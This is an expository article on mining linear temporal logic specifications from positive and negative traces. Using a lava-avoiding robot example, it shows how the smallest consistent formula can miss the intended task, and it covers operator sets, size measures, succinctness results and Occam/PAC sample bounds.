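# Whether the smallest temporal formula that fits the examples is the task a person meant

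## Inferring a task as the smallest formula that fits the examples

Specification mining recovers rules for a system's behaviour from recordings of that behaviour. Engineers need such rules to verify software, monitor running machines and give robots their tasks, but writing them by hand is slow and error-prone. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, describe the lack of usable specifications as a major bottleneck for verification. Instead of writing a rule, a person can mark some executions as acceptable and others as unacceptable, and a program can search for a formula that fits all the marked examples. Usually a great many formulas fit, and the standard choice is the shortest, which may not be the rule the person had in mind.

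### Traces and temporal formulas

A proposition is a yes-or-no fact about one moment of an execution. The running example is a robot crossing a floor, with two propositions, g (the robot is at the goal) and l (the robot is on lava). A trace is a finite sequence of moments, each written as the set of propositions true at that moment. The trace ∅ ∅ {g} has three moments, and the robot reaches the goal at the last one. The trace {l} ∅ {g} is the same except that the robot starts on lava.

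Linear temporal logic builds formulas from propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if-then), plus operators that refer to time. A formula is true of a trace if it holds at the trace's first moment. A bare g is therefore a claim about the start of the execution and nothing else. The four temporal operators reach further:

- F g, "eventually g", holds if g is true now or at some later moment. It is true of ∅ ∅ {g} and false of ∅ ∅ ∅.
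- G ¬l, "always not l", holds if the robot is off the lava at every moment from now to the end. It is true of ∅ {g} and false of ∅ {l} {g}.
- X g, "next g", holds if there is a next moment and g is true there. It is true of ∅ {g} and false of {g}, which has no second moment.
- (¬l) U g, "not l until g", holds if g is true at some moment and l is false at every moment before it. It is true of ∅ {g} and false of {l} {g}.

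Linear temporal logic originally described executions that never end. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, showed that the logic is less expressive on finite traces than it first appears. For example, on an endless execution F G g means that the robot eventually stays at the goal for good, while G F g means only that it keeps coming back. On a finite trace, both mean that the robot is at the goal at the last moment. Formulas that are true of exactly the same traces are equivalent, so a learner that returns one when the person meant the other has made no mistake.

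### Samples, consistency and size

A sample is a finite set of traces, each labelled positive (acceptable) or negative (unacceptable). A formula is consistent with the sample if it is true of every positive trace and false of every negative one. For example, F g is consistent with the sample whose only positive trace is ∅ ∅ {g} and whose only negative trace is ∅ ∅ ∅. The learner's hypothesis class is the set of formulas it may return, here all formulas over g and l that use the operators above.

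The size of a formula is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, which has one node for each occurrence of a proposition and one for each operator, including negation. For example, F g has size 2, and (¬l) U g has size 4 because it contains U, ¬, l and g. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) also counts syntax-tree nodes. Other measures of size can change which formula is smallest.

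Without negative traces in the sample, the smallest consistent formula is the constant "true", which accepts every execution and, as Neider and Roy point out, gives no insight into the examples.

### Searching by size

Neider and Gavran (2018) introduced the usual form of the problem in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, which is to compute a formula of minimal size that is consistent with a given sample. Their traces, unlike those here, are infinite and eventually repeat, though they note that the method adapts easily to finite ones. They also measure size by counting distinct subformulas rather than tree nodes, but the two counts are equal for F g, (¬l) U g and the intended lava formula below.

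Their procedure uses a SAT solver, a program that determines whether some setting of yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of constraints. For a fixed size n, one group of variables encodes the symbol at each of the formula's n nodes and which nodes are its children. A second group records whether each subformula is true at each moment of each example. The constraints make these truth values follow the meaning of the operators, and they require the whole formula to be true at the start of every positive trace and false at the start of every negative one. These constraints have a solution exactly when some formula of size n fits the examples, and the solution specifies such a formula. The learner tries n = 1, then n = 2, and so on, and stops at the first size that has a solution, so no smaller formula fits the examples.

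Finding the smallest formula does not require a solver. Bathie and colleagues start from an algorithm that generates all formulas of size 1, then size 2 and so on, and tests each against the sample. The number of formulas limits both approaches. Bathie and colleagues find that full enumeration does not get much beyond size 8, and Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, note that finding the minimal formula is NP-hard even for very small fragments of the logic. Both groups therefore built faster tools that do not guarantee the smallest formula.

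### The lava task

Suppose the person wants the robot to reach the goal and never touch lava. The formula for this task is F g ∧ G ¬l, which has size 6. The person labels the execution ∅ ∅ {g} as positive and ∅ ∅ ∅ as negative, instead of writing the formula down.

No formula of size 1 fits the examples. Neither g nor l is true at the first moment of the positive trace, and a constant has the same truth value on both traces. At size 2, ¬g and ¬l are true of both traces, while X g, G g and every formula that puts F, G or X in front of l are false of the positive one. Only F g fits, so the search ends there. Lava appears in neither example, so it is unsurprising that the smallest formula doesn't mention it.

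The person then adds a third execution, {l} ∅ {g}, as negative. F g is true of it and is therefore ruled out. The positive trace differs from this new one only in l at the first moment, and from the negative trace ∅ ∅ ∅ only in g at the last. A consistent formula therefore has to mention both propositions, which takes two leaves and a two-place operator, for a size of at least 3. None of the size-3 candidates works, because g ∧ l, g ∨ l, g U l and l U g are false of the positive trace, and g → l and l → g are true of ∅ ∅ ∅. Size 4 allows one additional ¬, F, G or X. Checking the possible placements gives only one consistent formula, (¬l) U g.

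| Trace | Label | F g | (¬l) U g | F g ∧ G ¬l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ ∅ {g} | positive | true | true | true |
| ∅ ∅ ∅ | negative | false | false | false |
| {l} ∅ {g} | negative | true | false | false |

The formula (¬l) U g is true on the first trace, where the robot reaches the goal at the third moment and is off the lava at both earlier ones. It is false on the second, where the robot never reaches the goal, and on the third, where the robot's only visit to the goal comes after a moment on lava.

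The last column is the one to notice. The intended formula fits all three labels too, and loses only because it is two nodes longer. The two formulas part ways on an execution such as ∅ {g} {l}, where the robot reaches the goal and then walks onto lava. (¬l) U g accepts this, since it places no condition on anything after the goal. The person would reject it, but no example so far has shown lava after the goal. (A learner without U among its operators would have returned something else again.)

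A published example has the same gap. Raha and colleagues describe a robot that empties office wastebins, with propositions for an office (o), a hallway (h), a rubbish container (c) and a wet area (w). From one positive and one negative trace, they suggest F(o ∧ F X c), which means that the robot visits the office and later the container. They then add two negative traces in which the robot crosses the wet area, and extend the formula to F(o ∧ F X c) ∧ G ¬w. Anyone who had heard the story would probably write the same formula. They offer it only as a possible separating formula and don't claim that it is the smallest. It has size 10, while X X X X o has size 5 and also fits all four traces, because only the positive trace has the robot in the office at the fifth moment. This is an incidental regularity, a pattern that separates the examples but is not part of the task.

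### Why learners limit size at all

If the formula does not have to be short, a mechanical method described by Neider and Gavran finds one that fits any sample in which no trace is labelled both positive and negative. For each pair of a positive and a negative trace, the method finds the first moment at which they differ and writes a formula for that difference, with as many X's as it takes to reach that moment. It joins the formulas for each positive trace with ∧, which gives a description that no negative trace meets, and then joins these descriptions with ∨. (On finite traces, the only difference may be that one trace has already stopped, which can be detected by a formula such as X X true, which requires at least three moments.) The size of the resulting formula is an upper limit on n, so the search by size is guaranteed to end.

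On the three lava examples, this construction gives X X g ∧ ¬l, which is true when the robot is at the goal at the third moment and off the lava at the first. The formula rejects ∅ {g}, where the robot reaches the goal a step sooner, and accepts ∅ {l} {g}, where it crosses lava on the way. With more positive traces, the formula becomes a long disjunction with one clause per trace. Neider and Gavran call this overfitting and say it is of little practical help. Neider and Roy add that such a list of differences fails to generalise the temporal patterns in the examples.

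Neider and Gavran give a different reason for going all the way to the smallest formula. They expect people to read the output, and they believe people understand small formulas more easily than large ones. This is still the usual justification. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, look for a minimal formula even when sensor faults may have corrupted the recorded traces. They let the formula misclassify a set fraction of the examples because, they argue, a longer formula with no errors would be harder to understand and so less useful.

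Neither the readability argument nor the overfitting argument is about what the person meant. The formula (¬l) U g is easy to read but is still the wrong task. The overfitting argument counts against long lists of special cases, but size is a rough way to detect them. The formula X X g ∧ ¬l, which mechanically describes one trace, has six nodes, and so does the intended rule, F g ∧ G ¬l. The two arguments give good reason to avoid very long formulas and to want a readable one, but they don't show that the shortest formula is especially likely to be right.

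There may also be more than one shortest formula. Had the person labelled ∅ {g} positive and ∅ ∅ negative, both F g and X g would fit at size 2. They differ in meaning because X g requires the goal specifically at the second moment. Neider and Gavran impose no preference among such formulas and leave the question to future work. Their learner returns whichever formula the solver finds first, though a user can ask it for further consistent formulas and compare them.

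### Fitting, predicting and recovering

Someone who runs such a learner and gets a formula back might believe any of three things about it.

- The formula fits the sample: it gives the right verdict on every labelled trace.
- The formula predicts new labels: on executions still to come, drawn from some source, it will rarely disagree with the person.
- The formula is the intended one: it accepts exactly the executions that the person would accept, including those that nobody has recorded or ever will. Returning a formula equivalent to the intended one is what "recovery" means from here on.

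Neider and Gavran prove that their method finds a smallest formula that fits the sample, and anyone can check the fit by evaluating the formula on the sample. They say that, unlike statistical learning theory, their method aims at a formula with no mistakes on the given examples. How well the formula predicts new executions depends on where those executions come from. Suppose that every recording stops as soon as the robot reaches the goal, and that the goal is not on lava. Then no recording can contain lava after the goal, so (¬l) U g agrees with the intended formula on every recording and its error rate is zero. Now let the robot keep moving after it reaches the goal, and suppose that in one execution out of ten it gets there without touching lava and then moves onto lava. The same formula, which differs from the intended one in both cases, is now wrong about a tenth of the time.

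Recovery is the strongest of the three. A formula equivalent to the intended one predicts perfectly on executions from any source, and it fits any sample the person labelled correctly. But a formula can fit such a sample, or predict perfectly on executions from one source, without being equivalent to the intended one.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, separate these claims in their theorems. Unlike Neider and Gavran's learner, theirs can choose traces and request labels for them. They prove that the returned formula fits all the labels. They also prove that it is equivalent to the target if the target is in the hypothesis class and the learner continues until no remaining candidate can be distinguished from its answer. For prediction, they show that if a finished formula agrees with the teacher on P fresh traces drawn at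 random from a source, then with confidence 1 − δ its error rate on that source is at most ln(1/δ)/P. After 60 agreements, for example, the error rate is at most about 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. They add that such a guarantee "does not imply exact equivalence".

In their experiments, a simulated teacher held a known target formula, so it was possible to determine exactly whether the learner had recovered it. In simulated environments (an office, a taxi, and rooms with a key and a locked door), a version of the learner that stops after comparing only a few rival formulas ended with a wrong formula in 135 runs. Up to 60 random tests exposed 3 of these failures, and up to 300 exposed 21. For the wrong formulas that the tests missed, the estimated error over 20,000 random executions was at most 0.2 per cent. When the traces were arbitrary sequences of events instead, 60 tests were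 enough to expose all 44 failures. The tests missed most failures in the environments because random behaviour there seldom produced an execution on which the wrong formula and the target disagreed.

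## How operators and size measures decide which formula is smallest

Before a learner can rank formulas by size, someone has to give it a list of operators and a rule for measuring size. Both choices affect which formula is smallest. For example, changing the list of operators can change the smallest formula even when the examples, labels and intended task stay the same.

### The lava examples in three languages

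The three examples are the same as before, with ∅ ∅ {g} positive and both ∅ ∅ ∅ and {l} ∅ {g} negative. With the usual eight operators (¬, ∧, ∨, →, X, F, G and U), the learner returned (¬l) U g, of size 4, instead of the intended F g ∧ G ¬l.

If the learner doesn't have U, it has to search formulas of size 5, because the only consistent formula of size 4 or less uses U. At size 5 it finds ¬l ∧ F g, which requires the robot to be off the lava at the first moment and to reach the goal eventually. Other formulas of size 5 also fit, such as ¬(F g → l), but they all have the same meaning. They all allow the robot to cross any amount of lava after the first moment.

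Now suppose we put U back and add a ninth operator, "avoiding". The formula "a avoiding b" holds if a is true now or at some later moment and b is false at every moment from now to the end. The formula "g avoiding l" has three nodes and is equivalent to the intended formula. No other formula with three or fewer nodes fits the examples, so the learner returns a formula for the intended task.

| Operators | Smallest consistent formula | Size | ∅ ∅ {g} | ∅ ∅ ∅ | {l} ∅ {g} | ∅ {l} {g} | ∅ {g} {l} |
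|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual eight | (¬l) U g | 4 | true | false | false | false | true |
| Without U | ¬l ∧ F g | 5 | true | false | false | true | true |
| With "avoiding" | g avoiding l | 3 | true | false | false | false | false |

All three formulas classify the three labelled traces correctly. The last two traces are unlabelled, and the person would reject both. The formula F g ∧ G ¬l can be written in all three languages, but only the third has a shorter equivalent.

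This trick works for any formula that fits the examples, whether or not it involves lava. If we give the formula a one-symbol name and add that name to the syntax, the formula has size 1. Even X X g ∧ ¬l, which merely describes the positive trace, can be shortened this way. "The smallest consistent formula" therefore doesn't identify a task until someone has fixed the language.

Adding a custom operator is similar to including F and G, which are also abbreviations. Bathie and colleagues define F a as a shortcut for true U a, and G a as a shortcut for ¬F ¬a. Neider and Gavran define them the same way, but their learner counts each operator as one node. If the abbreviations were written out, F g would become true U g, which has three nodes. The intended formula would become (true U g) ∧ ¬(true U l), which has eight, while (¬l) U g would still have four. The size gap between the intended formula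 and the wrong one would grow from two nodes to four.

Writing F out also shows why (¬l) U g is so small. F g is true U g, and (¬l) U g just replaces "true" with ¬l. *Property Specification Pattern Notes*, a guide for engineers who write temporal formulas by hand, recommends this substitution for adding "and no z in between" to a requirement that something eventually happens. The result suits someone who cares only about what happens on the way to the goal. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that should reach the goal without touching a wall or water "in the process", and writes this as (¬water ∧ ¬wall) U goal.

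A learner could also give some operators more weight than others. If U has weight 4 and every other node has weight 1, then (¬l) U g has a total weight of 7, and ¬l ∧ F g becomes the lightest consistent formula, with a total of 5. But no choice of positive weights makes the intended formula, F g ∧ G ¬l, lighter than ¬l ∧ F g, because the intended formula contains every symbol of the other one plus a G.

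### What counts towards size

Besides the number of tree nodes, published papers use several other measures of formula size. Neider and Gavran count distinct subformulas, so a repeated subformula counts only once, and Gaglione and colleagues use the same measure on finite traces. Roy and Huang count tree nodes but treat a negated proposition such as ¬l as a single leaf. Outside formula learning, *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) counts only operators and connectives, so propositions add nothing to the size.

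Neider and Gavran illustrate sharing with the formula (p U G q) ∨ (F G q). Its tree has eight nodes: ∨, U, p, G, q, F, G and q. It has only six distinct subformulas, namely p, q, G q, p U G q, F G q and the whole formula, because G q occurs twice. (It is only an illustration of the counting. The formula means the same as F G q, since p U G q can't hold unless F G q does.)

| Formula | Tree nodes | Distinct subformulas | Negated proposition as one leaf | Operators only |
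|---|---|---|---|---|
| F g | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (¬l) U g | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ¬l ∧ F g | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| F g ∧ G ¬l | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| (p U G q) ∨ (F G q) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

The lava formulas are in the same order in every column. On the three lava examples, the smallest consistent formula has the same meaning under all four measures, though it may be written differently. Counting distinct subformulas produces a tie between (¬l) U g and (l → g) U g. Each has four, because the repeated g in the second formula is counted only once. The two formulas are equivalent because l → g means the same as ¬l until the robot first reaches the goal. A person reading the output would surely prefer the first.

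On other samples, the size measure does change which formula is smallest. Suppose that ∅ {g} is positive and {l} ∅ is negative. If size is the number of tree nodes, ¬l, F g and X g tie at size 2, and the learner may return any of them. If a negated proposition counts as a single leaf, ¬l has size 1 and is the only smallest formula, so the learner returns "off the lava at the first moment" and leaves out the goal. If only operators count, l → g joins the tie because it has one operator, although its tree has three nodes.

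Counting repeated subformulas only once can reverse which of two formulas is smaller. A formula with seven tree nodes and no repeated part is smaller than (p U G q) ∨ (F G q) by the tree count, 7 to 8, but larger by distinct subformulas, 7 to 6. Each counting rule therefore favours some kinds of task. Treating negated propositions as leaves makes formulas for prohibitions smaller, while counting shared parts once means that repeats of a condition add nothing to a formula's size.

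### Exponential gaps between languages

The differences so far are only a few nodes, but they can be far larger when the language includes operators that refer to the past. Y a ("yesterday a") holds if there is a previous moment and a was true then. O a ("once a") holds if a is true now or was true at some earlier moment, and H a ("historically a") holds if a is true now and was true at every earlier moment.

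Adding past operators to the usual future ones doesn't let a person state any new requirement about an execution as a whole. But Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen (2002) proved in *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past* that, over infinite traces, it can make formulas exponentially shorter. Their example can be pictured as a control panel with a lamp and n switches, each represented by a proposition. The requirement is that whenever all the switches are back in their starting positions, the lamp is also as it was at the start.

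Write "first" for ¬Y true, which holds only at the first moment. Then at any later moment, O(first ∧ s₁) is true exactly if switch 1 was on at the start. The whole requirement becomes:

G( [(s₁ ↔ O(first ∧ s₁)) ∧ … ∧ (sₙ ↔ O(first ∧ sₙ))] → (lamp ↔ O(first ∧ lamp)) )

Each extra switch adds nine nodes, if ↔ counts as one operator. For ten switches the formula has 99.

Future operators can't refer back to the start from a later moment. A future-only formula can instead list the possible starts: if the switches begin in this position with the lamp on, then the lamp is on whenever they are in this position, and so on. Ten switches have 1,024 positions, and the list needs clauses for each. Laroussinie and colleagues show that, for n switches, every future-only formula for the requirement has a size of at least the order of 2ⁿ.

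Their argument goes through automata, machines that read a trace one moment at a time and remember only which of finitely many states they are in:

- Suppose that φ is a future-only formula for the requirement. It depends on nothing before the moment at which it is evaluated, so G φ treats every moment as a new start. It therefore requires the lamp to be the same at any two moments with the same switch positions.
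- An automaton that checks this has to remember what the lamp was doing for each of the 2ⁿ switch positions it has met. That takes at least the order of 2^(2ⁿ) states.
- A temporal formula of size m always has an automaton whose number of states is at most exponential in m. So m itself has to be exponential in n.

The number of distinct subformulas grows just as fast, so counting shared parts once doesn't remove the gap. Laroussinie and colleagues note that standard encodings give the same gap with only one proposition.

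One more operator, N, can make formulas exponentially shorter again. N a ("from now on, a") evaluates a as if the current moment were the first. Adding the two nodes G N in front of the panel formula makes it require that any two moments with the same switch positions also have the same lamp state. Without N, every formula for this stronger requirement is exponentially long, even with past operators.

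On finite traces, whether past or future operators give the smaller formula depends on the property. *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2023) compares formulas that use only future operators, evaluated at the first moment, with formulas that use only past operators, evaluated at the last. The two languages can express exactly the same properties, but the formulas can differ greatly in size. "Some later moment agrees with the first on every proposition" has a past-only formula whose size grows in proportion to the number of propositions, but every future-only formula for it is exponentially long. Reversing the traces swaps the roles, so every past-only formula for "the last moment agrees with some earlier one on every proposition" is exponentially long.

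One lemma in that proof is wrong as stated, but the theorem still holds. Artale and colleagues claim that even a nondeterministic automaton, which can guess, needs doubly exponentially many states to recognise that some two moments are alike. It needs fewer, because it can guess which moment will recur and remember only that one. The claim is true of the opposite property, that no two moments are alike, and the theorem follows from that because negating a formula barely changes its size. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) reports the same two-way gap on infinite traces, between ordinary linear temporal logic and a logic built from past-only formulas.

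These are worst cases, and few people want a lamp to track the starting position of ten switches. But whether the operators look forward or backward in time affects even the lava task. If a learner can use only ¬, ∧, ∨, → and the past operators Y, O, H and S (S is "since", the mirror image of U), and it evaluates each formula at the last moment, the smallest formula that fits the three examples is g ∧ H ¬l, which has size 5. It requires the robot to finish at the goal and never to have been on lava.

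That formula gets the lava condition right, unlike the future-only learner's. But it gets the goal wrong, because it rejects ∅ {g} ∅, where the robot reaches the goal and then moves on. In this language the intended task is O g ∧ H ¬l, which has size 6. In the only positive example the robot stops as soon as it reaches the goal, so "at the goal now" and "at the goal at some point" are both true at the end of the trace, and the first is smaller to write.

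### Short requirements with long formulas

A requirement that takes one sentence in English can take dozens of nodes in temporal logic. In 1999 Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, gave the example of an elevator that may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors there. In the notation used here, with "at" for being at that floor, their formula is:

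G((call ∧ F open) → ((¬at ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨ ((at ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨ ((¬at ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨ ((at ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨ (¬at U open))))))))))

The formula describes the elevator's movement in five stages: away from the floor, at it, away again, at it again, and then away until the doors open. The doors may open at any stage, which ends the sequence early. The formula's syntax tree has 40 nodes, but Neider and Gavran's measure counts only distinct subformulas, which gives a size of 20. If each negated proposition counts as a single leaf, the tree has 33 nodes.

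Dwyer and colleagues built a catalogue of such requirements so that engineers wouldn't have to work out the formulas themselves. Each entry combines a pattern, such as "p never happens" or "s responds to p", with a scope, the stretch of the execution over which the pattern has to hold. The scope accounts for much of the length. The formulas in *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, the catalogue's companion page, show how quickly a plain prohibition grows:

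- "Never p" is G ¬p, with 3 nodes.
- "Never p after q" is G(q → G ¬p), with 6.
- "Never p before r" is F r → (¬p U r), with 7.
- "Never p between q and r" is G((q ∧ ¬r ∧ F r) → (¬p U r)), with 13.

Requiring the robot to stay off lava only while it carries a parcel takes a formula more than four times as long as requiring it to stay off lava altogether. If "never p between q and r" were a built-in three-place operator, the formula for the first requirement would have 4 nodes. Dwyer and colleagues observe that most specification languages have no scope operators, even though many informal requirements are about segments of an execution.

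The catalogue page adds an operator, "weak until", to keep its formulas readable. p W q is like p U q, except that q need never happen if p always holds. With W, "p becomes true at most twice" is ¬p W (p W (¬p W (p W G ¬p))), which has 13 nodes. Replacing each W with its definition, G p ∨ (p U q), raises the count to 27.

Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources to find out whether real requirements fall into a few patterns, and 92 per cent matched the catalogue. The specifications came from published papers, other researchers and student projects, so they are not a random sample, and they were written by people verifying software and hardware rather than training robots. Even so, the result suggests that most requirements follow a small number of patterns. Counting tree nodes does not account for this, so it ranks thousands of short formulas that nobody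 would write ahead of a scoped prohibition that engineers use regularly.

Long formulas are also harder to learn in practice. Bathie and colleagues report that Scarlet, the strongest earlier tool that runs on ordinary processors, can't reliably learn formulas larger than size 15. The 13-node prohibition is near that limit, and the elevator rule is far beyond it. A learner whose language included scope operators could try both among the first few formula sizes it searched.

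### Choosing propositions and constraining the syntax

Someone also has to decide which facts the traces record. Suppose the robot logs f, "off the lava", instead of l. Then (¬l) U g becomes f U g, with size 3, and the intended formula becomes F g ∧ G f, with size 5. For these formulas, this has the same effect as counting a negated proposition as one leaf. If the robot logs only g, the third example becomes ∅ ∅ {g}, the same as the positive example, so no formula fits the labels. But removing irrelevant propositions can help, and Neider and Gavran did this in their leader-election study.

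Dwyer and colleagues distinguish traces that record states from traces that record events. With states, "p holds throughout" is as easy to write as "p never holds". With events, it is still easy to write that an event never happens, but "p holds throughout" has to mention both the event that made p true and the absence of any event that makes it false. A learner that measures size will therefore score the same requirement as simple for state traces and complicated for event traces.

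Users can also restrict the form of the formula directly. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool called ATLAS. Along with the examples, its user can give conditions that the formula's syntax tree must meet and quantities to maximise or minimise. The user might require a G at the root, for example, or ask for as few occurrences of some proposition as possible. Formula size is then only one of the quantities a user can choose to minimise.

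Zhang and colleagues motivate ATLAS with two processes that share a resource and must not use it at the same time. The propositions record which line of the program each process has reached. Given one normal run, an existing learner may return a single proposition, "process 0 is at its first line". Every run starts that way, so adding more runs may leave the answer unchanged. The analyst then asks for a formula G a, where a has no temporal operators, and asks that it mention the two critical sections (the lines where a process uses the resource) as much as possible. ATLAS returns G ¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁), which means that the processes are never in their critical sections at the same time.

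In a second example, the analyst adds a negative run in which both processes wait forever and asks for a formula of the form G(a → F b). A learner that accepts only this template may return "whenever process 0 is waiting, it eventually gets back to its first line". When the analyst also requires b to come after a in the program, ATLAS returns "whenever process 0 is waiting, it eventually enters its critical section". Both formulas have five nodes, so minimizing size would not have favored either one.

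The same approach works on the lava examples if the constraint is strong enough. If the formula must have the form a ∧ G b, where b contains l and no temporal operators, then the smallest consistent formula is the intended one, F g ∧ G ¬l, and no other formula of size 6 meets the conditions. Requiring only that l appear somewhere under a G is too weak, because it allows (G ¬l) U g, which has size 5 and imposes no condition on a robot that starts at the goal.

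A person who can state the strong constraint has already worked out much of the formula. She knows that part of the task must always hold and that lava belongs in that part, so the three examples only have to supply the rest. Zhang and colleagues say that their main intended users are specification experts and tool builders, although they expect such tools to translate constraints from ordinary language for everyone else. A constraint can also make the answer longer, as Gaglione and colleagues warn about templates. Here the smallest permitted formula has six nodes instead of four, but the person wanted the two extra nodes.

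Roy and Huang's method requires less from the user. Their learner can ask the user a question in ordinary language, such as whether a rejected execution lacks something required, and turn the reply into a partial formula. In their example, the target is that every pickup is followed later by a delivery, with no other pickup in between. The user replies only that the object should be delivered after a pickup. The learner turns this into G(pickup → F deliver) and tries formulas consistent with it first. It reaches the target after 16 labelled traces instead of 20.

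Such a hint can either remove formulas from the search or change the order in which they are tried. A wrong hint that removes formulas may remove the target. In Roy and Huang's experiments, hints that only changed the order, even wrong ones, never stopped the learner from finding the target.

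## What the Occam learning theorem guarantees

Once the operators and the size measure are chosen, the smallest consistent formula is well defined, apart from ties. According to the Occam learning theorem, a short formula that fits enough random examples will probably make few mistakes on further executions from the same source. This requires far more than a handful of traces, and it doesn't guarantee that the formula is the one the person meant.

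### Probably approximately correct learning

Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning, in 1984. In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, extended it to many more kinds of hypothesis. For traces and formulas, the set-up is as follows:

- A source produces executions at random. Each one is an independent draw from the same probability distribution, which the learner doesn't know.
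- A person labels each execution according to a fixed target formula.
- The error of a formula is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a new execution from the source.

A learner is PAC if, for every target in the class, every source, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, some number of examples is enough for it to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a formula with error at most ε. An efficient PAC learner must also run in polynomial time, and the number of examples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the target.

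"Approximately" refers to ε, the error rate the user will tolerate, and "probably" refers to δ, the tolerated probability of drawing a sample that leads to a formula with a higher error rate. If both are 0.05, at least 95 per cent of samples lead to a formula that is wrong on at most 5 per cent of new executions, but the user cannot tell from a sample whether it is one of the exceptions.

### Occam algorithms

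In *Occam's razor* (1987), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth showed that polynomial-time PAC learning is possible whenever a polynomial-time method can find a short, "nearly minimum" hypothesis that fits any given observations.

A textbook chapter, also called *Occam's Razor*, makes "nearly minimum" precise. Let n be the length of an example, s the size of the target and m the number of examples. A learner is an Occam algorithm if there are constants α ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ β < 1 such that every hypothesis it returns fits the sample and has size at most

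(n · s)^α · m^β.

The first factor lets the output be larger than the target by any fixed polynomial. The second lets it grow with the number of examples, but more slowly than that number. Without the limit β < 1, a learner could store the whole sample in a table and answer "no" to everything else. Kanade (2017), in *Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor*, does not count such a table as learning because the explanation is as long as the data. The mechanical formula from the first section has the same fault because it has one clause for each positive trace.

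A learner that returns the smallest consistent formula easily meets the size condition. The target fits every sample that the person labelled correctly, so the smallest consistent formula is never larger than the target, and α = 1 and β = 0 will do. (The chapter measures size in bits rather than nodes. With eight operators and two propositions, a node takes about 3.3 bits, so the difference is a constant factor.)

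### The proof

The proof works by counting formulas. Let H be a finite set of formulas, fixed before anyone draws the sample, and suppose the learner always returns a formula in H that fits the sample.

1. Take one formula in H whose error is more than ε. It agrees with the label of a random example with probability less than 1 − ε. Since the examples are independent, it agrees with all m labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m.
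2. H contains at most |H| formulas like this. The probability that at least one of them fits the whole sample is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most |H| · (1 − ε)^m.
3. Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), this sum is at most |H| · e^(−εm).
4. Requiring the last expression to be at most δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every formula in H with error above ε disagrees with some label. The formula the learner returns then has error at most ε. The argument doesn't depend on the source's distribution, so the same m works for all sources.

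Ngo (2011), in *Sample complexity for finite hypothesis classes*, rearranges the inequality to bound the error. For a given m, the error is at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/m, with probability at least 1 − δ. Roy and Huang's test on P fresh traces gave almost the same expression, ln(1/δ)/P, without the ln|H| term because their formula was fixed before the test. Here the learner picks its formula after seeing the examples, so the bound includes ln|H| to cover every formula it could have picked.

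The result for Occam algorithms follows from the count. If every output has at most (n · s)^α · m^β bits, then ln|H| grows no faster than m^β. The term εm in step 3 grows faster, so it exceeds ln|H| once m is large enough. As β approaches 1, the required number of examples goes to infinity.

### How many traces a temporal formula needs

Applying the bound requires counting temporal formulas. Any formula can be written without brackets by putting each operator before its arguments, so that F g ∧ G ¬l becomes ∧ F g G ¬ l. The string has one symbol per node. Eight operators and two propositions give 10 symbols, which form 10 + 10² + … + 10⁶ = 1,111,110 strings of length up to 6, so there are at most 1,111,110 formulas with six or fewer nodes.

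The intended lava formula has size 6, and there are 1,111,110 strings of up to six symbols from an alphabet of ten. For at most 5 per cent error with 95 per cent confidence, the bound is (ln 1,111,110 + ln 20)/0.05 = (13.92 + 3.00)/0.05, or 339 random labelled traces. Only 20,090 of the strings are formulas, and counting only those lowers the bound to 259. Allowing the constant "true" as an eleventh symbol raises the string-based bound from 339 to 350.

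The string count is crude, but it extends easily to larger targets:

| Target | Propositions | Strings up to that length | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava task, 6 nodes | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 339 |
| Lava task, 6 nodes | 100 | 1.6 × 10¹² | 622 |
| "Never p between q and r", 13 nodes | 3 | 3.8 × 10¹³ | 686 |
| Elevator rule, 40 nodes | 3 | 5.0 × 10⁴¹ | 1,981 |

These numbers are small because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of formulas. With ten symbols, each extra node adds about 46 traces, and adding 98 irrelevant propositions less than doubles the requirement. The same kind of count works in other logics. *SAT-Based PAC Learning of Description Logic Concepts* (2023) uses it for queries in a language for describing categories and their relations.

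The learner doesn't need to be given the target's size, which is six nodes. It searches formulas in order of size, and because the target fits the examples, the search always stops at size 6 or earlier. Only the calculation of the figure of 339 uses the target's size.

If she doesn't know it either, she can divide the allowed probability of failure, δ, among the formula sizes, giving δ/2 to size 1, δ/4 to size 2, and so on. Repeating the proof for each size then gives a bound that depends on the size k of the returned formula. With ten symbols and 95 per cent confidence, the formula's error is at most about 3(k + 1)/m. A formula of size 4 that fits 339 random traces therefore has an error of at most 4.4 per cent.

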